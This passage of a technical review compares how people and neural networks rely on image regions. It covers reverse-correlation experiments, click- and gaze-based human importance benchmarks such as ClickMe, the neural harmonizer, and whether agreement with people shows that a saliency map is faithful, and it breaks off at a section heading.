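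Daube and colleagues trained five networks with the same basic architecture on millions of generated faces. The first learned to place pictures of the same person close together. The second learned to name identities, and the third to name identities along with other properties such as age and expression. The fourth was an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The fifth, a view-invariant autoencoder, had to reconstruct the front view whichever way the head faced.

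For each participant and colleague, Daube and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of a network's internal activity to part of the ratings and used it to predict the rest, so the networks did not rate the faces themselves. They had also tried to predict the ratings without fitting any weights to people's answers, but failed. The comparison is looser than Song and colleagues' in this respect, because it shows what information about the ratings is available inside a network but not what the network would do with that information on its own.

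Good predictions could still come from the wrong features, so the researchers measured the overlap between two sets of predictions. Call the participant's rating $H$, the prediction from the network $N$ and the prediction from the generated face's shape $S$. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the rating, and it divides into a shared part and a unique part:

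$$I(H;N) = R + U_N, \qquad I(H;S) = R + U_S$$

The shared part, or overlap, $R$, is high when shape and the network both predict a person's ratings well on the same trials. If shape predicted one half of the ratings well and the network predicted the other half, the two could have equal mutual information with the ratings but little overlap.

Shape predicted the ratings, but texture hardly did. Of the five networks, the view-invariant autoencoder made the best predictions, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder, and both did about as well as shape. The better a network predicted people's ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those from shape. Adding the shape measurements to an autoencoder's activity did not improve the predictions, so the autoencoders already contained the shape information relevant to the ratings. This result is more specific than a correlation between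 two heatmaps, which might show that both observers use the nose but not whether they use its width or its colour.

A much simpler model predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoder. Daube and colleagues summarised the pixels with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation across a set of pictures, and predicted the ratings from the first 512 components. They also used reverse correlation to reconstruct the remembered faces from each model's predictions, and the autoencoders' versions were closer to people's than the pixel model's were. The clearest difference came from new pictures. Twelve other participants identified the colleagues' faces turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80 years or changed to the opposite sex. The pixel model matched people much less well than the autoencoders did on turned heads, although it did slightly better than the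 view-invariant autoencoder on aged faces. Testing only frontal faces could have suggested that people do something close to a pixel comparison. Song and colleagues used a single frontal face, so their study has the same limitation.

Participants also differed from one another in consistent ways. Models fitted to a participant predicted that person's ratings better than other people's answers did. A map averaged over all fourteen participants would have hidden these differences, and a network could match that average without matching any individual participant.

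Averaging across people hides more for some judgments than for others. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* reports ratings of 120 faces by 99 people. Differences between faces that the raters agreed on accounted for about 60% of the reliable variation in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% in ratings of trustworthiness. Pooling sixteen students is therefore reasonable for a question about gender. For trustworthiness, an experimenter would need a separate map for each person, with enough trials to make each map reliable.

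### From a person's template to a recogniser

The experiment can also use random values of a network's own features. In *Acquiring Visual Classifiers from Human Imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues drew a hundred thousand random points in a feature space, where each point is a list of measurements of the kind a recognition program computes from an image. They turned each point into a picture and asked online workers whether it looked like a car. The pictures looked like noise, but the average of the features behind the "yes" answers resembled a car with a dark road below and a lighter sky above.

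Since this classification image is already a list of feature weights, a computer can use it directly as a recogniser. Without having seen a single real example, it picked out cars, people, bottles, televisions and fire hydrants in photographs significantly better than chance. Vondrick and colleagues also used the human template to guide ordinary training. They trained a linear classifier with weights $w$ to recognise cars, but required those weights to stay close in direction to the human template $c$:

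$$\frac{w^\top c}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert} \ge \theta$$

A higher $\theta$ keeps the classifier closer to the template. The constraint improved performance when the researchers trained the classifier on one collection of photographs and tested it on another.

This is good evidence that the averaged noise contained real knowledge about cars, but it is less clear that the average shows the template people use when they see a car. The workers saw pictures reconstructed from features, so they could respond only to what the reconstruction preserved. Their backgrounds also affected the results. For a sports ball, the averaged noise showed a reddish ball for workers in India and a brown or orange one for workers in the United States, which Vondrick and colleagues link to cricket, American football and basketball.

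### Scenes described by people and vision-language models

More recent experiments have shown the same altered photographs to people and to vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. These experiments change the picture in fewer ways than classic reverse correlation does, and most don't produce a detailed map.

Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) came closest to a Bubbles experiment in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*. They covered photographs with randomly placed circles, leaving between 7% and 100% visible, and had 27 people and 24 networks sort them into 16 categories. Some models, especially those trained with language, classified the covered pictures more accurately than people did. But no model matched people's pattern of easy and difficult categories as well as people matched one another, and the best two reached only about half the human level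 of agreement on which categories get mixed up. Networks trained on images alone often labelled pictures "clock" or "bottle", perhaps because the circles resembled parts of those objects. They compared accuracy and confusions, not image regions, but the same kind of data could also produce bubbles images if each photograph had enough different masks.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared the image regions that people and models rely on to describe a scene. They covered each of 200 photographs one third at a time and collected descriptions from people and nine models released between 2017 and 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. A region counted as important if covering it changed the description a lot. The newer models described scenes about as well as the best human descriptions and had nearly eliminated errors such as missing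 or inventing objects. The only remaining type of error was relying on different regions than people did.

However, each comparison of regions used only three numbers per picture, and two unrelated sets of three random numbers correlate above 0.7 or below −0.7 about half the time. Murlidaran and Eckstein compared each model with the agreement among people and counted an error only when the model fell two standard deviations below it. That is a sensible safeguard, but a single picture still provides little evidence of what a model relies on, so conclusions have to rest on the whole set.

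A black rectangle also makes a photograph look unnatural. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, instead used an image generator to remove one object at a time and fill in the background. They made 1,306 variants of 307 scenes and collected 16,603 descriptions from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. They calculated an object's importance as one minus the average similarity between descriptions of the scene with and without it. They measured similarity by comparing numerical summaries of the descriptions' meaning.

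To estimate human agreement, Wen and colleagues divided the descriptions of each altered scene into two groups of about five. The groups agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the 19 vision-language models agreed with the first group in 57 to 65%. The true ceiling is probably above 73%, because sampling error in both small groups lowers that figure, so the models' shortfall may be larger than it appears. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to objects that were large, central or visually conspicuous, and less to the people in the scene. Object size explained the most. The researchers left out backgrounds and anything covering more than 30% of the picture, so the method can't assess their importance.

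### Faces that make models disagree

Random stimuli can be a weak test even with hundreds of participants. Guo and colleagues compared six networks with the same VGG-16 architecture but different training. For randomly generated frontal faces, all six predicted people's judgments of how different two faces look about equally well. The researchers then had a computer adjust pairs of faces until the networks' predictions diverged as much as possible. The networks differed clearly in how well they predicted people's judgments of these "controversial" pairs. Across the study, 864 people judged random or controversial pairs of three kinds: frontal synthetic faces, synthetic faces in different poses, and photorealistic faces.

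Three of the six networks did best over all conditions. One was trained to recover the 3D shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a picture, another to identify people from real photographs, and the third to classify objects. All six stayed below the noise ceiling. The best network also depended on the type of face. The network trained to recover 3D shape and the other scene properties was among the best on synthetic faces, and the one trained to identify people was best on photorealistic faces.

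Song and colleagues had concluded that human-like maps require practice at identifying people. The good result for the network trained on objects is a reason for caution about that explanation, though the tasks differ too much for a direct contradiction. Guo and colleagues also included the kind of control that Song and colleagues lacked, an autoencoder trained on the same photographs as the identification network. The identification network matched people better than the autoencoder did on photorealistic faces, but worse on synthetic faces in different poses, so practice at identification seems to help only with some faces.

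The same approach could improve a matched reverse-correlation experiment. Before testing people, a researcher could compute classification images for several networks around many base faces and choose the faces whose images differ most between networks.

### Using the experiment to test a saliency method

In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) used people to compare saliency methods. They applied 12 methods to 11 networks and made masked pictures that kept only the pixels a map ranked highest. Among networks, behaviour on the masked pictures was most consistent with a version of SmoothGrad (average correlation 0.73) and least consistent with deconvolution (0.66). They then showed 56 people pictures masked according to a network's maps. With the SmoothGrad version and only 5% of the pixels visible, people chose the right one of two objects 84% of the time. This was better than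 they did with masks based on human Bubbles data, which had taken about 36,000 trials to collect.

This shows that the selected pixels are useful to people, but it doesn't directly test whether the map describes the network correctly. Muzellec and colleagues validated their procedure against the similarity between two networks' maps, but a method that simply traced edges would produce similar maps for any two networks.

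With a matched experiment, a researcher can test a saliency method more directly by checking whether it predicts the network's own classification image. Using Song and colleagues' base face and VGG-Face, for example, the researcher would compute the classification image from the network's "female" score minus its "male" score, and repeat this with fresh noise to measure its reliability. The researcher would then apply the saliency method to the same score difference on the noisy faces, average the signed maps, and correlate the average with the classification image.

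The researcher may need to convert the saliency map before comparing it. For a linear observer with the template $(2, 1, 0)$ and the picture $(1, 3, 1)$, a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values produces $(2, 3, 0)$, and dividing by those pixel values recovers the template. Song and colleagues' noise contained only certain striped patterns, so the researcher would also have to remove everything else from the saliency map. The exact check with SmoothGrad would require Gaussian amplitudes instead of the uniform ones that Song and colleagues used. A method that assigns unsigned importance to regions would need an experiment with random masks instead.

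AlexNet is a useful control. Its classification image correlated with the students' at −0.04 and VGG-Face's at 0.73, so the two networks' images can't correlate with each other above about 0.65. A saliency method that gives nearly the same map for both networks must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. The researcher can also use a saliency map to predict how new noise will change the network's score, by multiplying the map by the noise and adding up the results. In white noise, the true classification image is the best possible map for this, so the saliency map's predictions can be judged against those of the classification image.

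People take part only in a separate comparison, which doesn't use the saliency map. They judge the same base face in the same kind of noise, and the researcher compares their classification image with one computed from the network's yes-or-no answers, taking the noise ceiling into account. A saliency method that correctly predicted AlexNet's classification image would pass the test even though that image has almost no correlation with people's.

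## Large collections of human importance maps as a benchmark

Song and colleagues collected 16,000 trials from students to get a classification image around one face. A benchmark that compares many networks on ordinary photographs needs human maps for thousands of pictures, and reverse correlation is far too slow for that. At three hours of one person's time per picture, the low end of the usual range, the 196,499 photographs in the ClickMe collection would take almost 600,000 hours to map this way. ClickMe's players spent at most seven seconds on each map, or about 920 hours altogether.

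Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, consider reverse correlation impractical for general object categories because these vary much more in appearance, position and lighting than the faces and artificial objects in earlier experiments. Most benchmarks therefore use clicks or gaze, which give a map of each picture after a single viewing.

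### What clicks and gaze record

People who click on the useful parts of a picture are reporting what they believe is useful, and they may be wrong, since people can recognise a dog without knowing which features they rely on. Reverse correlation avoids this problem because it measures which changes to the picture altered their answers. Eye tracking records where people look, which may differ both from what they believe is useful and from what they use.

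Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, describe several ways in which gaze can mislead. People tend to look at the centre of a picture even when what matters is elsewhere, and faces draw their eyes whatever the task. They also look at places where an object might be but isn't, and they can often tell what kind of scene it is without moving their eyes at all. A dark area in a gaze map is one that people didn't look at and so saw in little detail. A standard convolutional network processes the whole picture, so a dark area in its saliency map only means that the area contributed little to the score.

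The agreement score depends on how the human maps were collected. Müller and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with three kinds of human map: people's natural gaze while they categorised pictures, their gaze when asked to look deliberately at the relevant areas, and their selection of those areas by hand. For photographs of single objects, the areas selected by hand agreed best with the heatmaps. For indoor scenes, natural gaze agreed least, and for landscapes all three agreed equally poorly. A network can therefore score higher on one benchmark than on another simply because the people did a different task.

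A difference in resolution alone can also lower the correlation between maps that mark the same object. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) compared the gaze of 45 people with Grad-CAM maps and found that the two kinds of map had fundamentally different resolutions.

Eye trackers are also expensive, and Stefani and colleagues note that few free collections of gaze data exist as a result. SALICON, a collection of 20,000 photographs, uses mouse movements in place of gaze data. According to *There is More to Attention*, this assumes that pointing and gaze express the same perception.

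### Two guessing games

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues collected their clicks with Clicktionary, a web game for two people. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, while the other, the student, sees a blank square and has to type the name of the object. As the teacher drags the mouse over the photograph, the game uncovers patches of 18 by 18 pixels for the student until the student names the object or skips it for a penalty. Each new patch must lie close to the last one. The players swap roles after every round. The human importance map is the average number of patches at each pixel over all pairs.

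The two main experiments had 46 and 14 participants and covered 100 ImageNet photographs each. Maps from random halves of the participants had rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.79. A rank correlation compares the order of the pixels by importance, not the values themselves. The student's answer is a useful check because it shows that the uncovered patches were enough to recognise the object. But the teacher chose the patches, unlike in a Bubbles experiment, so the game doesn't test whether other parts of the picture would have worked as well.

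Clicktionary was limited to a few hundred pictures because it needed pairs of players who were online at the same time. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network, VGG16, and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints the parts most informative for recognising that category. The network receives only the painted parts, somewhat enlarged. A round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earned more points for faster recognition, and the top players won gift cards. In eight months, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps, an average of 2.4 per photograph.

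Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues found no sign that players had learned to click on whatever helped their network partner recognise the object. The network recognised the object in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and the second half of the games played by the 200 most frequent players. For ten photographs used in both ClickMe and Clicktionary, the maps from the two games had a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.55 between Clicktionary's two experiments. The network could still have affected the maps, because its recognising a picture ended the round, and if that happened early, the map contains only what the player painted first.

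To test whether the clicked regions help, the researchers had 120 people judge very quickly whether a partly hidden photograph contained an animal. People shown ClickMe regions reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while those shown SALICON regions did so only when the whole picture was visible. Like Gosselin and Schyns's control experiment with faces, this shows that the regions are enough for the task, but not that people rely on them when the whole image is visible.

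Clicks and gaze also give very different maps of the same photographs. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues ran Clicktionary on pictures from SALICON and found a correlation of only 0.14 between the two sets of human maps. A saliency map that matched the clicks perfectly would therefore correlate just as weakly with the SALICON maps.

### Eighty-four networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency maps from 84 networks with the average ClickMe map of each photograph. Most were convolutional networks, but they also included vision transformers and networks trained to resist misleading changes to a picture. The researchers used gradient maps throughout because the method works the same way on every network and has no settings to tune.

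For each network, they computed the rank correlation between its map and the human map of each photograph, averaged the correlations across photographs, and divided the average by the human split-half correlation of 0.66. They call the result "alignment". DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, at 38%. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network, classifying 85.8% of photographs correctly, but its alignment was only 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%.

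Agreement with people fell as accuracy rose only among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. BagNet33 was less accurate than DenseNet121 and also agreed less with people. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the Clicktionary maps. They suggest that part of newer networks' accuracy may come from shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that tend to occur with certain objects.

### The map that ignores the picture

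As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged ClickMe maps over many photographs, which produced a map that is mostly a bright area in the middle. They then correlated this map with the human maps of individual photographs. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than the average map did, even though it contains no information about the individual photograph or the network.

Fel and colleagues think this centre bias comes from where objects appear in ImageNet photographs, not just from a habit of clicking in the middle. The 2018 study by Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues shows how much the bias contributes to agreement between players. Two players' maps of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58, while two players' maps of different photographs had an average correlation of 0.18, or 31% of that value.

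A network that scores below the average map may still pick out something specific to each photograph. A partial correlation can separate that from centre bias. If $r_{NH}$ is the correlation between the network's map and the human map, and $A$ stands for the average map, then:

$$r_{NH\cdot A} = \frac{r_{NH} - r_{NA}\,r_{HA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NA}^2)(1-r_{HA}^2)}}$$

Suppose the maps of two networks each have a correlation of 0.25 with the human map, and so does the average map. Controlling for the average map, the partial correlation with the human map is about 0.15 for a network whose map has a correlation of 0.5 with the average map, and about 0.26 for one whose map is uncorrelated with it. The benchmark gives both networks the same score, even though the second captures much more of what is specific to the picture. Part of the decline in agreement could arise this way if the gradient maps of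 newer networks are less concentrated in the middle.

### What the 38% is a percentage of

DenseNet121's score of 38% corresponds to a raw correlation of 0.38 × 0.66, or about 0.25. But the split-half correlation is not the noise ceiling, because Fel and colleagues compared the networks with the average map from all the players, not half of them. If the halves are equivalent, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the ceiling at about 0.89:

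$$\rho_H = \frac{2 \times 0.66}{1 + 0.66} \approx 0.80, \qquad \sqrt{\rho_H} \approx 0.89$$

Dividing 0.25 by 0.89 gives about 28%. This is only an estimate, because many photographs have just two or three players, too few to divide into equivalent halves. On the published scale, a perfect model would score about 135%, not 100%.

The correction multiplies every score by about 0.74, which makes the agreement look weaker but doesn't change the order of the networks or the direction of the trend. The raw correlation falls from about 0.25 for DenseNet121 to about 0.15 for ConvNeXt.

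Other papers use other denominators. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' maps with the gaze of individual viewers and uses the average correlation between two viewers as the upper bound. This was 0.27 in one viewing task and 0.25 in the other. Suppose each person's gaze map is a pattern that everyone shares plus independent personal differences. A model that predicted the shared pattern exactly would correlate at about $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$ with an individual viewer's map, almost twice the supposed upper bound. Percentages from this study therefore can't be compared directly with those from the ClickMe benchmark.

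### How people use the regions

Two observers can find the same regions important and still use them differently. Fel and colleagues tested this with 199 people and the 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of which showed animals. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels against a scrambled background, starting with the most important. Participants had about half a second to decide whether the picture contained an animal. A network's answer counted as "animal" if its top category was an animal.

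The researchers then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. They scaled the results by each observer's accuracy on the intact pictures, because people in a hurry make mistakes even when they can see everything. Again, the more accurate networks tended to resemble people less. BagNet33, which classifies a picture from small local patches, matched people most closely. That design may simply suit it to pictures that are mostly hidden.

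Networks that agreed more with the ClickMe maps also tended to do better on this test, but the correlation was only 0.51. For the Clicktionary maps it was 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though those maps determined which parts of the picture were uncovered. A network's agreement score is at best a rough guide to how it behaves when only part of the picture is visible.

### Training a network on the benchmark

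Fel and colleagues also used the human maps to train networks. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the usual training loss when a network's gradient map $G$ differs from the ClickMe map $H$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i G)^+ - z(P_i H)^+ \big\rVert_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

$P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so the network can match the rough location of the clicks without matching every pixel, which makes sense because clicks are imprecise. The function $z$ gives each map a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the maps are compared by pattern rather than by the overall size of the gradient. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which concentrates the penalty on regions that are more important than average. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong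 labels, and the last term discourages large network weights $\theta_j$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the terms. For photographs without a ClickMe map, the researchers left out the first term.

Training raised a vision transformer's agreement score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. With the corrected ceiling, 72.6% becomes about 54%. Fel and colleagues measured agreement on photographs outside the training set, so the network had learned something general about where people click. But the loss directly rewards gradient maps that resemble click maps, and the benchmark measures the same resemblance. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the network now recognises objects as people do.

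Measurements outside the loss provide better evidence. The harmonized vision transformer matched people much more closely in the test with partly hidden animals, although it had not been trained on that task. Its attention maps, however, did not become more like the human maps. Attention rollout, which traces how information passes between the patches of a picture, produced maps that correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.38 for the harmonized network and 0.393 for the ordinary one. Fel and colleagues infer that harmonizing changes how the network uses information in its decisions, but not where its attention goes.

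The 2018 study had already trained a network's attention maps on ClickMe. This raised agreement from 64% to 89%, on a scale where 100% is the correlation between two players. When Linsley and colleagues replaced the ClickMe maps with plain rectangles around the clicked regions, agreement still reached 76%. About half of the improvement therefore required only the rough position and size of those regions.

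Researchers have also trained networks on gaze-like data. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers on SALICON, tests whether the improvement is limited to easy photographs in which everyone looks at the same thing. It also divides each photograph's improvement by the gap between its starting correlation and a perfect 1. If viewers disagree, the ceiling is below 1, so this overstates the room for improvement. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 covers a third of the distance to 1, but two thirds of the distance to a ceiling of 0.7.

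### Newer networks

The same group returned to the question in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a review that covers hundreds of networks and uses smoothed gradients. As accuracy increased, agreement with ClickMe rose, peaked at an adversarially trained ResNet50 (one trained on pictures altered slightly to fool it), and then fell steeply.

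According to the review, the best network captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. The 2018 study used a similar phrase for the network's correlation with human maps divided by the correlation between human maps. If the phrase means the same in the review, and human agreement is still 0.66, the network's raw correlation is about 0.33, so it explains only about a tenth of the variance in the ranks in the usual statistical sense.

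Linsley, Feng and Serre also report that recent networks have become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. In one set of recordings, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined, and a second set showed a similar reversal. Harmonized networks predicted the neurons better, which is further evidence that the training changed more than the gradient maps. However, the review cites earlier studies in which more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes, so higher accuracy has not reduced every kind of similarity to biological vision.

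In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues used ClickMe to study how the training objective affects a network's agreement with people. They trained eleven networks with the same design on different mixtures of two tasks, labelling pictures and modelling what pictures look like. Agreement with ClickMe was highest when the modelling task had a weight of 0.3, and lower when a network did only one task. The best weight for five other comparisons with people was higher, up to 0.8. The training objective alone can therefore change the agreement score, but the study does not test whether agreement keeps falling in the most accurate networks.

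Their maps also differed from plain gradient maps. The classifier worked on compressed versions of the photographs. To keep the gradient of the compression step from dominating the result, the researchers projected importance onto pixels with the decoder, which turns the compressed version back into a picture. Their scores are therefore hard to compare with those of the 84 networks.

### Models or gradient maps?

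A falling agreement score could mean that more accurate networks rely on regions that people consider less important, or that gradient maps have become a worse description of what the networks rely on.

The choice of saliency method can affect agreement with people more than the choice of network. In 2017, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues compared three kinds of map of one network, VGG16, with the Clicktionary maps. The correlation was 0.33 for LRP and 0.03 for a sensitivity analysis, which measures how the score responds to changes in the picture. Class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, reached 0.10 in one experiment and 0.06 in the other, even though the researchers had picked the version that agreed best with people. The gap between LRP and the sensitivity analysis is about 0.30, three times the gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt in raw correlation. This comparison is rough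 because the two studies used different photographs and human data.

The vision transformer is another example. Its gradient map scored 28.7% before harmonizing, but its rollout map had a correlation of 0.393 with people's clicks. If that is a raw correlation, it corresponds to about 60% on the benchmark's scale. Even if it is already normalized, it is higher than the gradient score of any of the 84 networks. Rollout isn't necessarily the better map, because it doesn't measure what the output depends on, but using it would have changed this network's place in the ranking.

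The peak in the 2025 review is an adversarially trained network, which is also suggestive. Fel links robustness to explanations that match human reasoning, particularly in networks whose output can't change faster than their input. This limit directly constrains the gradient. Robust networks may rely on more human-like features, or their gradients may just be easier to read.

Fel and colleagues found that the trade-off remained when they reduced the maps to a quarter and a sixteenth of their size, so fine speckle in the gradient can't be the whole explanation. But this kind of blurring can't restore regions where the gradient is close to zero, as it was at both redundant pixels in the flat-region example. If more accurate networks have more backup evidence of this kind, their gradient maps could match human importance maps less closely even though the networks use the same regions as before.

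The strongest evidence that the models have changed comes from the tests that don't use gradient maps. More accurate networks also differed more from people when animals were partly hidden, and recent networks predict monkey neurons less well. Neither result shows which parts of a whole photograph a network relies on. The partly hidden pictures are also unlike the networks' training data, and people had chosen which regions to uncover, which may put a network that relies on other regions at a disadvantage. These results give good reason to think the networks have changed, but the ClickMe scores alone don't show that they rely less on the regions people click on.

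Repeating the comparison with maps from random masks would test more directly whether gradients explain the decline. At the 8,000 masks per photograph that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50, testing 84 networks on 1,000 photographs would require 672 million masked pictures, compared with 84,000 backward passes for gradients. A smaller study could start with DenseNet121, ConvNeXt and the adversarially trained ResNet50. If ConvNeXt's maps still matched the clicks least, gradients would be a much less likely explanation for the decline.

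## Whether agreement with people shows that a saliency map is accurate

In the 2017 comparison by Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, LRP maps of VGG16 matched human maps much better than maps from a sensitivity analysis did. It is tempting to conclude that LRP describes VGG16 more accurately. The argument for ranking methods this way is:

1. The human map shows what people use to recognise the object.
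2. The network uses the same things.
3. Therefore, the method whose maps match the human maps best is the most accurate.

Clicks and gaze give weak support for the first premise, but an experimenter could replace them with reverse correlation. The second premise is harder to support. Researchers usually compute a saliency map to find out what the network uses, so they can't assume the answer when they choose the method. If they already knew what the network uses, they could compare the map with that directly and wouldn't need data from people.

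Good performance doesn't establish the second premise either, because a model can perform well without using the same features as people. In Song and colleagues' experiment, AlexNet judged gender well, but its classification image did not resemble the students'. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the mistake of judging a map's accuracy by its agreement with people "the pitfall of plausibility". Scores based on this agreement compare the map with human knowledge that is independent of the model, and the model may rely on textures or overfitted details that people wouldn't think of.

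The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a method can match people without describing the network at all. The Fisher vector classifier, for example, recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Suppose a horse photograph is divided into 100 squares, with the horse filling 30 and the watermark filling four in the corner. The human map marks the 30 horse squares and an accurate saliency map marks the four watermark squares, so their correlation is −0.13. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier, might mark 15 squares along the horse's outline, the four watermark squares and six others. Its correlation with the human map is 0.38, so ranking the two methods by agreement with people would put the edge detector first.

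### A pixel that matters without carrying information

The watermark does at least help to predict the label. A model can also depend on part of a picture that has no relation to the label. Suppose that objects in one category ($y = 1$) are brighter than those in another ($y = -1$), but that the lighting, $d$, varies from picture to picture regardless of category. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a patch on the object and $x_2$ the brightness of a patch of background, each measured from its average:

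$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses this model $f$, where $d$ can be any disturbance that affects both measurements. If $d$ has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the object patch alone gives the right category 84% of the time. The background patch alone is no better than guessing, but the two patches together always give the right category. In a dark picture of a bright object, with $y = 1$ and $d = -2$, the object patch has a value of −1, so it looks as if it belongs to the darker category. Subtracting the background patch's value of −2 gives the correct answer, 1.

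Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from $x_1$. The gradient of $f$ is $(1, -1)$, so an accurate map must give the background patch as much weight as the object patch. But a person who marks the patches that distinguish the categories will leave the background out. If we add a third patch that the model ignores and drop the signs, the accurate map $(1, 1, 0)$ has a correlation of only 0.5 with the person's map $(1, 0, 0)$, while an inaccurate map that omits the background patch has a correlation of 1.

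People may well correct for lighting too, without knowing it. Ahumada and Lovell's listeners gave negative weight to the frequencies on either side of the tone, which would make sense in everyday listening, where a change in overall loudness affects neighbouring frequencies together. Reverse correlation can reveal a negative weight like this, but clicks probably can't, and this limitation could explain part of the mismatch between an accurate map and a click map.

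Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, draw a different conclusion from the same example. They think a method should mark a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the target, and they fault the gradient, LRP, LIME and integrated gradients for marking suppressors. Their reasons are practical. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted might wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease, or reject a sound model.

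That is a good reason to tell the doctor what role age plays, but it doesn't make the map inaccurate about the model. Repainting the background patch changes only $x_2$, and the output changes with it. The output stays the same when the lighting changes, because both patches change together. A map that assigns a number to each pixel can't show that the output depends on the patch but not on the lighting.

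Haufe and an earlier group of co-authors proposed a method called Pattern that leaves the suppressor unmarked. It measures how each feature varies with the model's output, which gives $(1, 0)$ here. Reverse correlation would give the same map if the experimenter used the natural variation between pictures as the noise and did not correct for the correlation between the two patches. The standard correction turns $(1, 0)$ back into $(1, -1)$. Only the corrected map tests faithfulness, because it shows which patches the output depends on, while Pattern shows which patches vary with the output.

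### Cases where human agreement ranks methods well

The second premise is sometimes true, and then agreement with people should rank methods sensibly. *GLIMPSE*, a paper by Guanxi Shen that introduces a saliency method of that name, has enough data to check this for one vision-language model, Qwen-VL 2.5. Shen applied six methods to the model's answers to questions about photographs and compared the maps with human attention maps for the same questions. Shen also ran a deletion test and an insertion test. The deletion test removes patches in the order a map ranks them and tracks how quickly the model loses confidence in its answer. The insertion test restores the patches to a blurred picture.

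Shen's method agreed best with people, with a rank correlation of 0.25, and did best of the six on both tests. When the tests covered the top 30% of patches, the insertion test ranked the methods in the same order as human agreement did, except that the bottom two swapped places. The order in the deletion test was only slightly different. The human maps did better than all six methods. With 30% of the patches removed, they had a deletion score of 0.589, compared with 0.617 for GLIMPSE (lower is better), and an insertion score of 0.502, compared with 0.424 (higher is better). On average, then, the model depended on the regions that people attended to.

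*There is More to Attention* reports a similar pattern for a vision transformer that classifies Mexican buildings. The human maps came from the gaze of people trying to identify the architectural style. Seven saliency methods ranked in nearly the same order by correlation with gaze as by the deletion test, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The insertion test gave a different result for one method, a version of LRP for transformers, which ranked third in the deletion test but last in the insertion test.

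These results are the best support for human benchmarks, but both studies had to hide parts of the pictures to validate the human ranking. The two rankings could also agree simply because a noisy map scores badly on any test. Testing six or seven methods on a single model can't show whether the rankings would still agree for a model that relies on something else.

Even for Qwen-VL, the average includes cases where the GLIMPSE map and people disagreed. In the tennis image, the map highlighted the court's surface and lines, while people attended to the player. When asked whether some rowers were going forward or backward, people attended to the boat, while the map highlighted the oars and the splash. Shen warns that agreement with people doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and that scoring maps by agreement can penalise them for showing valid evidence that people didn't use. The warning is right,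 but the examples would be stronger if Shen had recoloured the court or erased the player to check that the map was correct.

Elsewhere, Shen nearly makes the argument that this warning undermines. An earlier study, which used a different saliency method, found a rank correlation of −0.20 between its maps and the same collection of human maps, and concluded that such models look at different things than people do. Shen attributes the low figure to the method and argues that the models "aren't intrinsically misaligned". The deletion results give some reason to trust GLIMPSE, but the rise in correlation from −0.20 to 0.25 doesn't, because a method that favours prominent objects could also produce it. The two studies also used different models.

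### Randomising the network

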